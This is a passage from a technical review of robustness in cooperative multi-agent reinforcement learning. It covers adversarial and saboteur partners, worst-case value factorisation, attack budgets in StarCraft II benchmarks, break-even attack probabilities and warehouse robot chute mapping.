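| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
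| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The learner learned nothing from plain adversarial training because the adversary would not collect coins. With the rationality constraint, the learner reached 0.65. The adversary was probably acting to lower that figure when it was measured, so it isn't directly comparable with self-play's 0.98.

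Self-play scores 0.96 under the lowest-return attack, as well as any method and better than both methods designed to make the learner robust. Under the highest-regret attack, it scores 0.16. Both attacks obey the same constraint, so the lowest-return attack could have found the partner that held the self-play agent to 0.16. The 0.96 therefore mostly reflects a failed search for the worst partner. Lauffer and colleagues say that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

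PAIRED with RPG ranks first by the lower of each learner's two scores, at 0.84, and adversarial training with RPG ranks second, at 0.72. Adversarial diversity with RPG scores only 0.25, although it did very well in the kitchens. These lower scores are upper limits on what the learners can guarantee, because a better search might find a rational partner with whom they score even lower.

Lauffer and colleagues also tried an attack without the constraint. The attacker collected no coins, which left every learner with a score of exactly 0, so the results couldn't show which learners were robust and which were fragile.

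### Saboteurs who satisfy the constraint

The definition of a rational partner is weaker than it looks. Suppose the learner in the first game can also leave, which gives both players 0 whatever the adversary does.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the partner leaves, C, D and E all earn 0, so all three are best responses. E now satisfies the constraint, although it still earns −1 with any partner who stays. The adversary can go back to playing E, and the learner's best reply is to leave.

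The same thing happens whenever some partner can determine the return alone, which is possible in both of the paper's main test games. In Cramped Room, a cook who stands in front of the plate dispenser all episode keeps the score at 0, so every policy is a best response to that cook, including blocking the dispenser. In STORM, a partner who never picks up a coin has the same effect. Taken literally, the constraint therefore rules out no policy in either game.

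Partners with a handshake convention can also be best responses. A best response only has to do well in the situations that arise with one particular partner, so if signalling doesn't reduce the reward, a handshake partner is a best response to a companion who always gives the signal.

Lauffer and colleagues don't discuss either case. They acknowledge that the RPG algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge to rational strategies, but these examples show problems with the definition rather than the algorithm.

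Their agents still avoided sabotage, probably because of how they learned. An adversary learns to block the dispenser only if blocking raises its return with the manipulator. If the manipulator keeps that return the same whatever the adversary does, the adversary has no incentive to learn blocking or anything else.

The manipulator could still do harm by keeping the adversary from learning. In the game with the option to leave, a learner who stays earns an average of 0 against an untrained adversary that chooses evenly among C, D and E. Against a trained adversary, a learner who mixes A and B would earn 0.5. A hostile manipulator would therefore prefer to leave every time, so that the adversary stays untrained.

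Partner-play regularisation discourages sabotage, because the adversary still gains a little by cooperating with the learner and so learns to avoid E. It also gives the adversary practice in the situations where a handshake partner would start to sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues introduced it to keep agents from meeting unfamiliar behaviour, but it may also be a large part of why training excludes saboteurs. Training without it in a game with a blocking move would show how large its effect is.

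A stricter definition might require the adversary to be a best response to a partner who takes every available action with at least a small probability. E would fail, because C earns more whenever the partner stays. A handshake partner would usually fail too, because its companion would sometimes miss the signal by accident, and sabotaging the companion would then reduce reward.

### Limiting the adversary with data

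A designer can limit the adversary to behaviour that resembles known partners, instead of asking what a partner might want. Paresh Chaudhary and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called GOAT. As Loo and colleagues describe it, GOAT builds on an earlier method that trains a generative model on a varied population of partners. The model represents each partner's way of playing as a short list of numbers, and can produce new partners from lists that fall between those of existing ones. GOAT's adversary searches these lists for partners with whom the agent does badly.

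If the original partners in the first game played only C, D or mixtures of the two, a well-fitted model wouldn't produce a partner who always plays E, so the adversary couldn't choose one. The option to leave wouldn't change this, because the limit depends on how partners behave, not on whether their behaviour is a best response. The adversary could also choose partners who are slow or make mistakes, if the population includes them, whereas the rationality constraint would exclude many such partners.

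The protection depends on which partners the generative model learns from. If LIPO supplied them, the model might learn to reproduce their sabotage. The adversary also can't find a convention unlike any in the data, such as passing anticlockwise when every recorded cook goes clockwise. RPG can find such a convention using only the rules of the game. The two limits could be combined, with the generative model supplying realistic mistakes and RPG looking for missing conventions.

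### How much harm a saboteur does in a pool

A few saboteurs among many partners may not matter much. Loo and colleagues trained new agents on different populations of partners and tested them in five kitchens with three sets of unfamiliar partners. Although LIPO had produced far more sabotage than CoMeDi in the particle game, agents trained with LIPO's partners served more dishes than those trained with CoMeDi's on all three sets (5.66 versus 5.34, 6.42 versus 6.25, and 4.88 versus 3.75).

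This result is weak evidence that sabotage is harmless, and even weaker evidence that it helps. Nobody counted sabotage in these kitchens, and all the test partners came from methods that minimise cross-play, so some of them may have been saboteurs too. But the result makes sense if training averages over a pool of partners, because one saboteur among eight wastes only about an eighth of the agent's practice. In plain adversarial training, the saboteur is the agent's only partner, so all the practice is wasted.

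### When training should include sabotage

Sabotage belongs in training if a teammate might really behave that way and the team can do something about it. A compromised teammate might sabotage the team, but an unfamiliar teammate who shares the reward usually won't, even if its conventions are odd.

The second condition depends on the task. In the original game with A and B, practice against E is useless however common saboteurs are. With the option to leave, it has a use. If a saboteur turns up with probability $q$ and other partners play C or D, a learner who stays and mixes A and B evenly earns

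$$0.5(1-q)-q=0.5-1.5q$$

on average. It should leave only if $q$ is above one third. An adversary that plays E in every episode would teach it to leave every time, which gives up half a point per game when there are no saboteurs. Sabotage should therefore appear in training about as often as the designer expects to meet it, unless the agent can learn to recognise a saboteur during play.

Some teams limit the damage from a hostile member without special training. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that discuss a survival scenario and agree on a ranking of useful items. In one experiment, a member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team. Performance barely fell, whatever the team's size. This is probably because the group compromises between its members' views, which dilutes a bad ranking. This also dilutes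 an expert's ranking, so these teams don't make full use of their best member. Compromise can't protect two cooks who share one plate dispenser, because one cook can stop all the work and the other can't outvote them.

Most teams are more likely to have a partner who reacts late or inconsistently than a saboteur, but the rationality constraint tends to exclude late or inconsistent partners because few of them are a best response to anyone. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports training agents with such partners. Each type of agent had ten separate training runs and played 6,000 episodes with each family of test partners, nearly all of them unfamiliar. The agents trained with delayed and inconsistent partners did no worse with competent ones. A partner who is merely slow still responds to what the agent does, so the agent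 can learn from it.

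## Should each agent plan for its own worst case or the team's?

Agents that always work with the teammates they trained with can still face an unfamiliar environment. Each agent must then act on its own observations, often without being able to ask the others what they are preparing for. If one robot prepares for a slippery floor and another for weak motors, their precautions may be incompatible.

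### Splitting a team's value

Most methods for cooperative teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. Once deployed, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history of observations and actions.

Value factorisation connects the two stages. The algorithm learns a team value $Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a)$ for the joint history $h$ and joint action $a$, and builds it from individual values $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 individual values per step instead of nearly 9.8 million joint actions. This works if the individual-global-max condition holds, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, define as

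$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)\in\arg\max_a Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a).$$

In words, if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team ends up with a best joint action.

In some tasks, no individual values give the best joint action in every case. Suppose agent 1 should lift when a light is green and wait when it is red, but only agent 2 can see the light. Agent 1's values can't depend on the light, so they can't give the right action for both colors.

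Three methods are standard. VDN adds up the individual values to get the team's value. QMIX combines them with a neural network in which raising an individual value never lowers the team's value. QTRAN learns the team's value separately and adds training penalties that push the agents' preferred actions towards the best joint action. It is the most flexible of the three, although *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that QTRAN's proofs don't show that it can represent every task where the condition can hold.

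VDN and QMIX can make a team over-cautious even when the agents don't plan for the worst case. Son and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents explore at random, action A earns −5.3 on average and B or C earns −4. VDN gives each agent one value per action, whatever its partner does, so it prefers B or C and the team gets 0. QMIX made the same mistake in the experiment, while QTRAN found the payoff of 8. In a larger game, four predators were rewarded for catching prey together and penalized if one caught it alone. When the penalty was high, the VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey.

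### Separate worst cases

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show how hedging can go wrong when each agent simply takes the worst case of its own values. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the environment follows either model $P_1$ or model $P_2$. The models differ only in what happens when the agents choose different actions.

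| Joint action | Team value under $P_1$ | Team value under $P_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team should choose the same action twice, which guarantees 0.7. Under either model, the team values are exact sums of the individual values below.

| | Value under $P_1$ | Value under $P_2$ | Agent's own worst case |
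|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, action 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, action 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2, action 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, action 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Going by their own worst cases, agent 1 chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1. This guarantees the team only 0.6.

The agents go wrong because their individual worst cases can't both happen at once. If both choose action 1, agent 1's worst case comes from $P_1$ and agent 2's from $P_2$. These worst cases add up to 0.5, although the team would get 0.7 under either model.

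The result also depends on how training happens to divide the credit, because each agent's value is only a share of the team's value and its minimum changes with the split. Suppose we add 0.5 to both of agent 1's values under $P_1$ and subtract 0.5 from both of agent 2's. The team values and each agent's preferred action under $P_1$ stay the same. The worst cases are now 0.2 and 0.1 for agent 1, and 0.2 and −0.1 for agent 2, so both choose action 1 and the team is safe.

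### A shared worst case

Qu and colleagues therefore take the worst case of the team's value. Let $Q^{\mathcal U}_{\text{tot}}(h,a)$ be the lowest team value that any model in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ gives to joint action $a$. Their robust version of the individual-global-max condition requires

$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q^{\text{rob}}_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q^{\text{rob}}_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)\in\arg\max_a Q^{\mathcal U}_{\text{tot}}(h,a).$$

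Their Theorem 1 gives a way to choose the robust individual values. Let $\bar a$ be the joint action with the best worst case, and let $P^*$ be the model that is worst for the team when it takes $\bar a$. Every agent then uses its ordinary values under this one model:

$$Q_i^{\text{rob}}(h_i,a_i)=Q_i^{P^*}(h_i,a_i).$$

The theorem assumes that all agents share one global uncertainty set and that this set is rectangular, so the outcome of each joint action can change independently of the others. It also assumes that the agents' pooled observations reveal the full state, although no single agent has to know it. Finally, it assumes that every model in the set has individual values that satisfy the ordinary condition, though Qu and colleagues note that only $P^*$ needs to.

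Rectangularity matters more than the informal summary of the theorem suggests. Without it, giving both agents the same model doesn't fix the counterexample. When both agents choose action 1, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are tied, so either could be $P^*$. If both agents use $P_1$, they choose actions 2 and 1. If both use $P_2$, they choose 1 and 2. Neither pair is the robust choice. The values Qu and colleagues present do lead both agents to action 1, but agent 1's come from $P_2$ and agent 2's from $P_1$.

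The proof can fail because the worst model for $\bar a$ may still give some other joint action a higher value. The proof works if a single model is worst for every joint action. A rectangular set contains such a model, but the set of just $P_1$ and $P_2$ isn't rectangular. Making it rectangular adds a model that follows $P_1$ when the agents choose 1 and 2, and $P_2$ when they choose 2 and 1. This model's team values are the worst-case column of the first table, so its best joint actions are the robust ones.

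But VDN and QMIX can't represent that column. For VDN, the two matching pairs would need the same total value as the two mismatched pairs, but the totals are 1.4 and 1.0. QMIX fails because agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does. If VDN is trained on all four joint actions equally often, its closest fit favours actions 2 and 1, the same mistake the agents made with separate worst cases. The team therefore needs both a shared worst case and a factorisation that can represent it.

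In another of the paper's examples, planning for the worst case makes factorisation easier. The team values in the training environment are 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, which VDN can't represent as sums of per-agent values. Under the worst-case model, every joint action is worth 0.4, which VDN can represent. But every joint action then satisfies the robust condition, including the one that earns 0.4 in the training environment, where the best earns 1.0.

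### The training targets

In practice, the agents don't have to find $P^*$. Qu and colleagues apply the robust backup to the team's value during training, and the individual values adjust through VDN, QMIX or QTRAN. At each update, the algorithm moves the team's value towards a target. For a contamination set with radius $\rho$, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}(h',\bar a'),$$

where $h'$ is the next joint history and $\bar a'$ combines the agents' preferred next actions. For a total-variation set it is

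$$y=r+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\eta-\max\{\eta-Q_{\text{tot}}(h',\bar a'),\,0\}\Big].$$

Another network learns $\eta$ for each state and joint action. The bracket equals the smaller of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $\eta$, minus $\rho\eta$. In the earlier example of two robots moving a load, carrying it together leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. At radius 0.3 the best choice of $\eta$ is 10, and the average of the bracket is $7-3=4$, the same robust value as before. Any other $\eta$ gives a lower average, so a badly trained network makes the team more pessimistic than the designer intended.

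Both targets rest on the assumption that the worst possible future is worth 0, which would be true if the team could enter a failure state with no reward and no exit. The contamination target is then the ordinary target with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$, as Farhat and colleagues also observed. In the building experiments below, a discount factor of about 0.997 makes the agents look roughly a day (288 five-minute steps) ahead. A radius of $\rho = 0.01$ would cut this to about six hours, and a radius of 0.1 to less than 50 minutes.

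The total-variation target includes the same cut, which shortens the horizon, and it also ignores the luckiest outcomes. Its average is $1-\rho$ times the mean of the worst $1-\rho$ share of outcomes. For the load, the worst 70% of outcomes average 5.7, and 0.7 times that is 4. If the next state is certain, there are no lucky outcomes to ignore, so the two targets are the same.

If a contamination-trained team does better than an ordinary one, the designer could have gotten the same improvement by lowering the discount factor. The experiments would show that caution about bad outcomes helps only if teams trained with total variation did better than teams trained with contamination at the same radius.

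### Heating buildings in other climates

The main experiments use SustainGym, a set of simulators for energy problems. Each agent controls the heating or cooling in one zone of a building. It observes its own zone's temperature and shared information such as the outdoor temperature and the heat from sunlight. The team loses reward for using energy and for letting temperatures drift from their targets.

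Qu and colleagues trained on the first 200 days of weather data from Tucson. They tested a seasonal shift using days 400 to 600 in Tucson, and a combined shift using the same days in New York. The table gives normalised returns averaged over five training runs, where 1 would mean no penalty.

| Training | Season: VDN | Season: QMIX | Season: QTRAN | Combined: VDN | Combined: QMIX | Combined: QTRAN |
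|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

Total variation has the highest average in every column. Under the combined shift, it cuts the underlying cost by about a third with VDN, 8% with QMIX and 23% with QTRAN. But the runs vary a lot, and the gain is about three standard errors with VDN, about one with QTRAN and less than one with QMIX. A method developed for warehouses did almost as well with VDN, scoring 0.624 after training on five cities. The choice of factorisation matters as much as the hedge, since QTRAN without a hedge scored higher in New York than VDN or QMIX did with either hedge.

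If the total variation and contamination uncertainty sets had similar radii, a shorter horizon could account for more than half of the VDN and QMIX gains under the combined shift and about a third of the QTRAN gain. Total variation beats contamination in all six columns, which suggests that caution about outcomes helps beyond the effect of a shorter horizon, but none of the six differences exceeds two standard errors.

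The ordinary teams may also have had less tuning. Qu and colleagues chose the radius by training in Tucson and checking results in Tampa and Honolulu, but they don't report tuning an ordinary team's discount factor the same way. Tuning can improve performance under disturbances even without a robust objective. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) varied 15 training settings, including the discount factor, across 18 tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. Choosing the best settings for each task raised performance under disturbances by 34.78% on average. No discount factor was best everywhere, but smaller ones helped in short episodes.

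That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the settings using the same kinds of performance they reported. They also changed many settings together and didn't test value factorisation, so their results can't show how much of Qu and colleagues' gain comes from the discount factor. The results do show why the comparison needs an equally tuned ordinary team.

The building rewards raise another problem. They are never positive, so a future worth 0 is the best possible one, not the worst. At a radius of 0.1, the contamination target would change a future value of -100 to -90, as if a disruption helped the team. Qu and colleagues add a constant when they report returns, but they don't say whether they did so in training. They guarantee that the robust value is a lower bound for any environment in the set, but that guarantee would fail without such a shift.

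For contamination, the shift wouldn't change which policy is best, because adding the same constant to every reward in a fixed-length episode doesn't change how policies rank. The best policy is therefore the same whether the target is pessimistic or optimistic about disruptions, which is another reason to attribute contamination's gains to a shorter horizon.

### Noisy observations in StarCraft

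Qu and colleagues also tested VDN and QMIX on a hard *StarCraft II* map where three units fight five enemies. After training, they added random noise to each unit's observations of enemy positions. With robust training, the win rate rose well above that of ordinary training at small radii, then fell as the radius grew. They attribute the fall to excessive caution.

However, all the robust teams in this experiment used contamination, so the radius only controlled how heavily they discounted future rewards. Tuning the discount factor alone could produce the same rise and fall. A somewhat shorter horizon can make learning more stable because the targets rely less on the network's estimates of the distant future, but a very short horizon gives too little weight to winning.

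The theory doesn't cover this test either. It assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the true state, which noise prevents. Even if the observations are treated as part of the environment, Gaussian noise changes practically all of them, so the noisy game is outside the contamination set at any radius below 1. Li and colleagues also found that teams that cope well with changed dynamics don't necessarily cope with corrupted observations. The method did help with the noise, but this is weak evidence that it helped by preparing the team for a worse environment.

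### Returns in the training environment

Qu and colleagues say that robustness in teams need not lower returns in the training environment, and that it sometimes raised them. In single-agent learning, they say, caution often lowers these returns. They explain the difference by arguing that caution in teams reduces errors caused by partial observation and decentralised execution.

The claim is plausible for teams that haven't finished learning. No robust policy can outperform the best decentralised policy in the training environment, so if a robustly trained team scores higher there than an ordinary team, the ordinary team must have failed to learn that best policy. It might have had too little training, a factorisation that doesn't fit the task or an unhelpful discount factor. Villin and colleagues saw a similar result when their maximin agent outscored an agent trained to maximise average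 return with the same partners.

The evidence for the claim is a chart of returns in six cities, including Tucson. The closest results in the table above come from Tucson in a different season, where total variation gained 0.021 to 0.045 and contamination lowered VDN's score by 0.008. These differences are small, and the teams trained for only 600 episodes. A small hedge may therefore do no harm at that stage, or even help. But a team that had already found the best policy for Tucson could not gain from a hedge there, and would lose reward if it switched to a worse policy as a result.

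## What worst-case training costs when nothing goes wrong

Robust training that lowers reward in the training environment can still be worthwhile if disturbances are frequent or harmful enough. Judging this requires scores for both the ordinary team and the robust team, each with and without disturbances.

### The break-even probability

Let $L$ be the loss, the number of points by which the ordinary team outscores the robust one when nothing goes wrong. Let $G$ be the gain, the number of points by which the robust team leads under disturbance. If a share $p$ of episodes includes a disturbance, the robust team has the higher average when

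$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Suppose robust training lowers a team's average score from 95 to 90 in clean episodes and raises it from 40 to 80 in attacked ones. The team loses 5 points on average when it isn't attacked and gains 40 when it is, so robust training breaks even when 5/45, or about 11%, of episodes are attacked. If 5% are attacked, the robust team averages 2.75 points less than the ordinary one, and if 20% are attacked, it averages 4 points more.

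The calculation works for motor failures because their frequency doesn't depend on how the team trained. Attackers, however, may prefer fragile targets. If they strike the ordinary team in 10% of episodes and leave the robust team alone, the ordinary team averages 89.5 and the robust team 90, even though 10% is below the break-even probability. The formula also gives equal weight to points lost in routine operation and under attack, which makes sense for soup deliveries but not for drones that might crash into people.

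### Limited attacks in StarCraft

Yuan and colleagues report all four scores for ROMANCE, which trains a team against a population of attackers with a limited budget. The results date from 2023, so they don't show which methods are best now. The teams fought on six *StarCraft II* maps, with five training runs per method. The attackers' budget was four to eight forced actions per battle, depending on the map.

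One team trained with ordinary QMIX and another with random attacks. Two more used earlier adversarial methods, RARL and RAP. RARL, from Pinto and colleagues, trains a team against a single learned adversary, and RAP uses a population of adversaries instead. The table shows win rates averaged over the six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95.3 | 74.6 | 32.4 |
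| Random attacks | 96.4 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| RARL | 87.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| RAP | 93.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| ROMANCE | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

On these averages, ROMANCE loses no clean performance, so it beats ordinary training at any attack rate. It did lose some clean performance on three of the six maps. The largest loss was on 8m, where the clean win rate fell from 98.2% to 94.3% while the win rate against learned attackers rose from 42.7% to 86.2%. This gives a break-even attack probability of 3.9/47.4, or about 8%. But the margin of error on the clean loss is about 4 points, so the true break-even probability could be anywhere from zero to about 15%.

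RARL loses more, about 8 points without attacks, and gains about 25 against learned attackers, for an average break-even probability of 24%. On the map 1c3s5z, it lost 11.9 points without attacks and gained only 0.1 under attack, which puts the break-even at 99%. Against random attacks it did worse than ordinary training on average, so no rate of random attacks would justify it. Yuan and colleagues blame the pessimism that comes from aiming at the worst case. Unstable training may also contribute. On one map, RARL's win rate without attacks averaged 80.6% with a margin of error of 27.5 points, which suggests that some runs went well and others failed.

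Training with random attacks did not lower average performance when there were no attacks, and it raised the win rate against learned attackers by 21 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that random or weak attacks help a team explore. This could also explain why training for robustness sometimes raises scores when nothing goes wrong.

The learned attackers came from separate runs of ROMANCE, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. Yuan and colleagues also didn't train a new attacker against each finished team, and one trained that way might lower the 83.1%.

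### Full control of a teammate

Li and colleagues put their Bayesian method, also from 2023, through a harsher test. They froze each team and trained an adversary to control one agent for the whole episode, repeating this for every agent in each of five training runs. The tasks were the matching game, a foraging game and a *StarCraft II* battle of four units against three. They compared their method with M3DDPG, ordinary MADDPG and ordinary MAPPO, as well as a method designed to resist false observations and a version of their own without beliefs about which agent is compromised.

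Without attacks or other disturbances, the Bayesian team performed about as well as MAPPO, the method it builds on, so its break-even probability should be close to zero. Under attack, it came close to the highest reward achievable in each task and did as well as a team that knew from the start which agent was compromised. Li and colleagues also averaged results over several kinds of disturbance, including random teammates, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. On this average, the Bayesian team beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in *StarCraft II*.

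The most recent of these results is for MIR3, which trains agents without an adversary and penalises them for reacting to history. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, published in a journal in 2025, tests MIR3 on six *StarCraft II* tasks, a quadrotor swarm and a robot swarm. The baselines included M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE, which treat every other agent as a potential adversary, and ROM-Q, which trains against separate threat scenarios. Each method again had five training runs, and each frozen team faced a new adversary. MIR3 was more robust than the baselines and kept its clean performance. The preprint reports the same advantage when two of five units are compromised.

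The MIR3 preprint and the Bayesian paper report different behavior for M3DDPG in the battle of four units against three. In the Bayesian paper, M3DDPG's units follow the saboteur away, as MADDPG's do. In the MIR3 preprint, the robust baselines, including M3DDPG, mostly ignore the saboteur, but they no longer concentrate their fire and still lose. The same method can apparently produce units that are too easily misled by a teammate in one implementation and too cautious in another.

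Both papers also give the *StarCraft II* team a spare unit, because a saboteur can make the standard battles unwinnable. In the clean test, four healthy units therefore face three enemies and should usually win. An over-cautious team might still win nearly all of these battles, so the tests might not reveal a drop in performance that would show up in a harder fight.

Robust training can also take longer, which clean scores don't measure. For the simulated robot swarm, one training epoch took 0.61 seconds with MADDPG, 0.63 with MIR3, 1.57 with ERNIE, 2.16 with M3DDPG and 2.82 with ROMAX. Even if M3DDPG's clean score doesn't fall, it takes more than three times as long to train as MADDPG. A designer with a fixed computing budget could use the extra time to train or tune an ordinary team instead.

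### Ten robots in an arena

In the robot trial, ten small robots had to gather in one place in a two-metre-square indoor arena. The researchers copied the team's and the adversary's policies directly from simulation. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best baseline. Its robots gathered without following the adversary, whereas in the other robust teams the adversary misled one or more robots.

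Ordinary MADDPG failed completely in the arena, though it had done better in simulation. It is harder to tell how much of this result is due to sabotage, because the real robots also had noisy sensors and motors that didn't behave exactly as in the simulator. The 14.29% compares two robust methods under attack, so it doesn't measure how much performance a healthy swarm loses through robust training. Measuring that would require comparing robust and ordinary teams in the same arena without an adversary, using an ordinary team that can at least handle the real motors.

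### How robust ordinary teams already are

The gain from worst-case training depends on how badly an ordinary team does under disturbance. Li and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study using MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a variant for teams whose agents learn different policies. They count 82,620 experiments (18 tasks × 34 training configurations × 5 random seeds × 27 tests), which took about 230,000 GPU hours.

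Of the 27 tests, one had no disturbance, 13 measured the team's return during a disturbance, and 13 measured resilience, which Li and colleagues define as the return after a disturbance has stopped and left the team in an unusual state. A power grid is robust if it keeps most of the lights on during an earthquake and resilient if it restores power quickly afterwards.

| What the disturbance changes | Sources of disturbance | Strength | Number of types |
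|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, a greedy attack, a learned attack | 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one | 6 |
| Actions | A random policy, a greedy worst-case policy, a learned attack | 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one | 6 |
| Environment | Different masses, velocities and similar quantities | Worst of 50 runs | 1 |

Teams that scored well without disturbances also tended to score well under mild ones, but this link weakened steadily as disturbances did more damage. The correlation between the damage and the strength of the link had an absolute value of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A designer who expects only small disturbances may therefore get much of the benefit of worst-case training by training a better team with ordinary methods, but scores without disturbances are a poor guide to how a team will handle severe ones.

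Robustness to one disturbance also only weakly predicted robustness to another. MADDPG performed better with disturbed actions, and the other two algorithms with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't generalise across observations, actions and the environment, or between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. Their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that scores correlate less across these categories than within them, so some robustness may still carry over. The tests also used ordinary teams, whose robustness was a by-product of training. A team trained against an adversary might generalise better or worse.

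Reports conflict on whether the Bayesian method protects teams against corrupted observations. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that a team trained against compromised teammates also withstood corrupted observations. They reasoned that false observations do harm only by changing what agents do. The 2025 study, which shares several researchers with the earlier one, cites the Bayesian method as an example of one that remains vulnerable to such observations.

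If robustness doesn't carry over to disturbances the team didn't train for, the break-even probability rises. For example, something might go wrong in 12% of episodes, with the same loss of 5 points and gain of 40 as before. If the team trained for all of these disturbances, worst-case training gains 4.8 points on average and loses 4.4, so it is barely worthwhile. If half of them are sensor faults, where the training makes no difference, it gains only 2.4 points and still loses 4.4.

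### Tuning the ordinary team

An ordinary team may also do badly under attack simply because of its training settings. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Picking the best settings for each task raised clean performance by 52.60%, resilience by 60.34% and robustness by 34.78% on average.

Some changes helped in most tasks, such as letting the critic learn faster than the policy. Other findings went against common practice. For example, having all agents share one network often lowered clean, robust and resilient performance, particularly where agents had different jobs. Early stopping also helped, but this was almost guaranteed because Li and colleagues saved the version of each team with the best combined performance on these three measures, then compared it with the final version on the same measures.

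Tuning also changes the break-even probability. If it raises the ordinary team's clean score from 95 to 97 and its attacked score from 40 to 60, the loss without an attack grows from 5 to 7 and the gain under attack shrinks from 40 to 20. The break-even probability rises from 11% to 26%.

Robust methods benefit from tuning too. With the settings chosen for ordinary teams, ERNIE's clean performance rose by 89.43%, its robustness by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%. The Bayesian and MIR3 papers use the same settings for every method they compare. This is fairer than tuning only the new method, but it still favours whichever method the settings suit best.

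### Chutes in a warehouse

Some designers can replace the radius with a list of situations that have already occurred. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) do this for Amazon's sorting warehouses, where robots carry packages to chutes that each serve one destination. If a destination has too few chutes, its excess packages go through sorting again. Each agent represents a destination and can request up to ten new chutes at a time. An optimiser then divides the available chutes to maximise the sum of the agents' values.

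Liu and colleagues had trained an ordinary team for this task, but it did badly when package arrival patterns changed. They therefore divided four years of arrival data into 21 groups by week number, estimated an arrival pattern for each group, and trained the team for the worst of the 21. Checking every group at every step would be slow, so a second learner predicts which group will be worst for a given state and joint action. In simulation, the method reduced recirculation by 80% on average.

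The set is based on past weeks, so every pattern in it resembles something the warehouse has handled. But the second learner picks a group separately for each state and joint action, so the worst case can combine the most difficult hours of different weeks. The team also doesn't prepare for some realistic changes, such as a general surge in volume, because Liu and colleagues hold the total number of packages per day constant and vary only their destinations and arrival times.

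Planning for the worst group can also increase total recirculation. Suppose one policy recirculates 100 packages on an ordinary day and 1,000 on a peak day, and another recirculates 300 and 990. Worst-case training prefers the second policy, which recirculates 10 fewer packages on each peak day but 200 more on each ordinary one. It would reduce the total only if more than 200/210 of days, or about 95%, were peak days. A policy could reduce recirculation by 80% on average and still increase it in quiet weeks, so a warehouse manager would need the figure for each group. The team's reward also depends on more than recirculation. It subtracts one point for each recirculating package and two for each newly assigned chute, and a policy might reduce recirculation partly by using more chutes.

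### Choosing the radius or attack budget

Where no such list exists, researchers mostly set the strength of the hedge by hand or by trial and error. Yuan and colleagues chose a budget for each map and left an automatic search to future work. For MIR3, the researchers tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 on one *StarCraft II* map and chose 0.0005 because performance collapsed at higher values, both with and without attacks. Qu and colleagues picked their radius by checking performance in other cities.

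When researchers reject robust training settings with poor clean performance, the settings they keep will tend to show only a small drop in it. The small drops in these papers may therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the settings, and the drops may be larger in a new task where nobody has repeated the search.

A designer who can estimate the probability of a disturbance can use that estimate to decide how strongly to hedge. The table illustrates this with three hypothetical hedges.

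| Hedge | Clean score | Attacked score | Average at 5% | Average at 10% | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 40 | 92.25 | 89.5 | 67.5 |
| Moderate | 93 | 70 | 91.85 | 90.7 | 81.5 |
| Strong | 85 | 80 | 84.75 | 84.5 | 82.5 |

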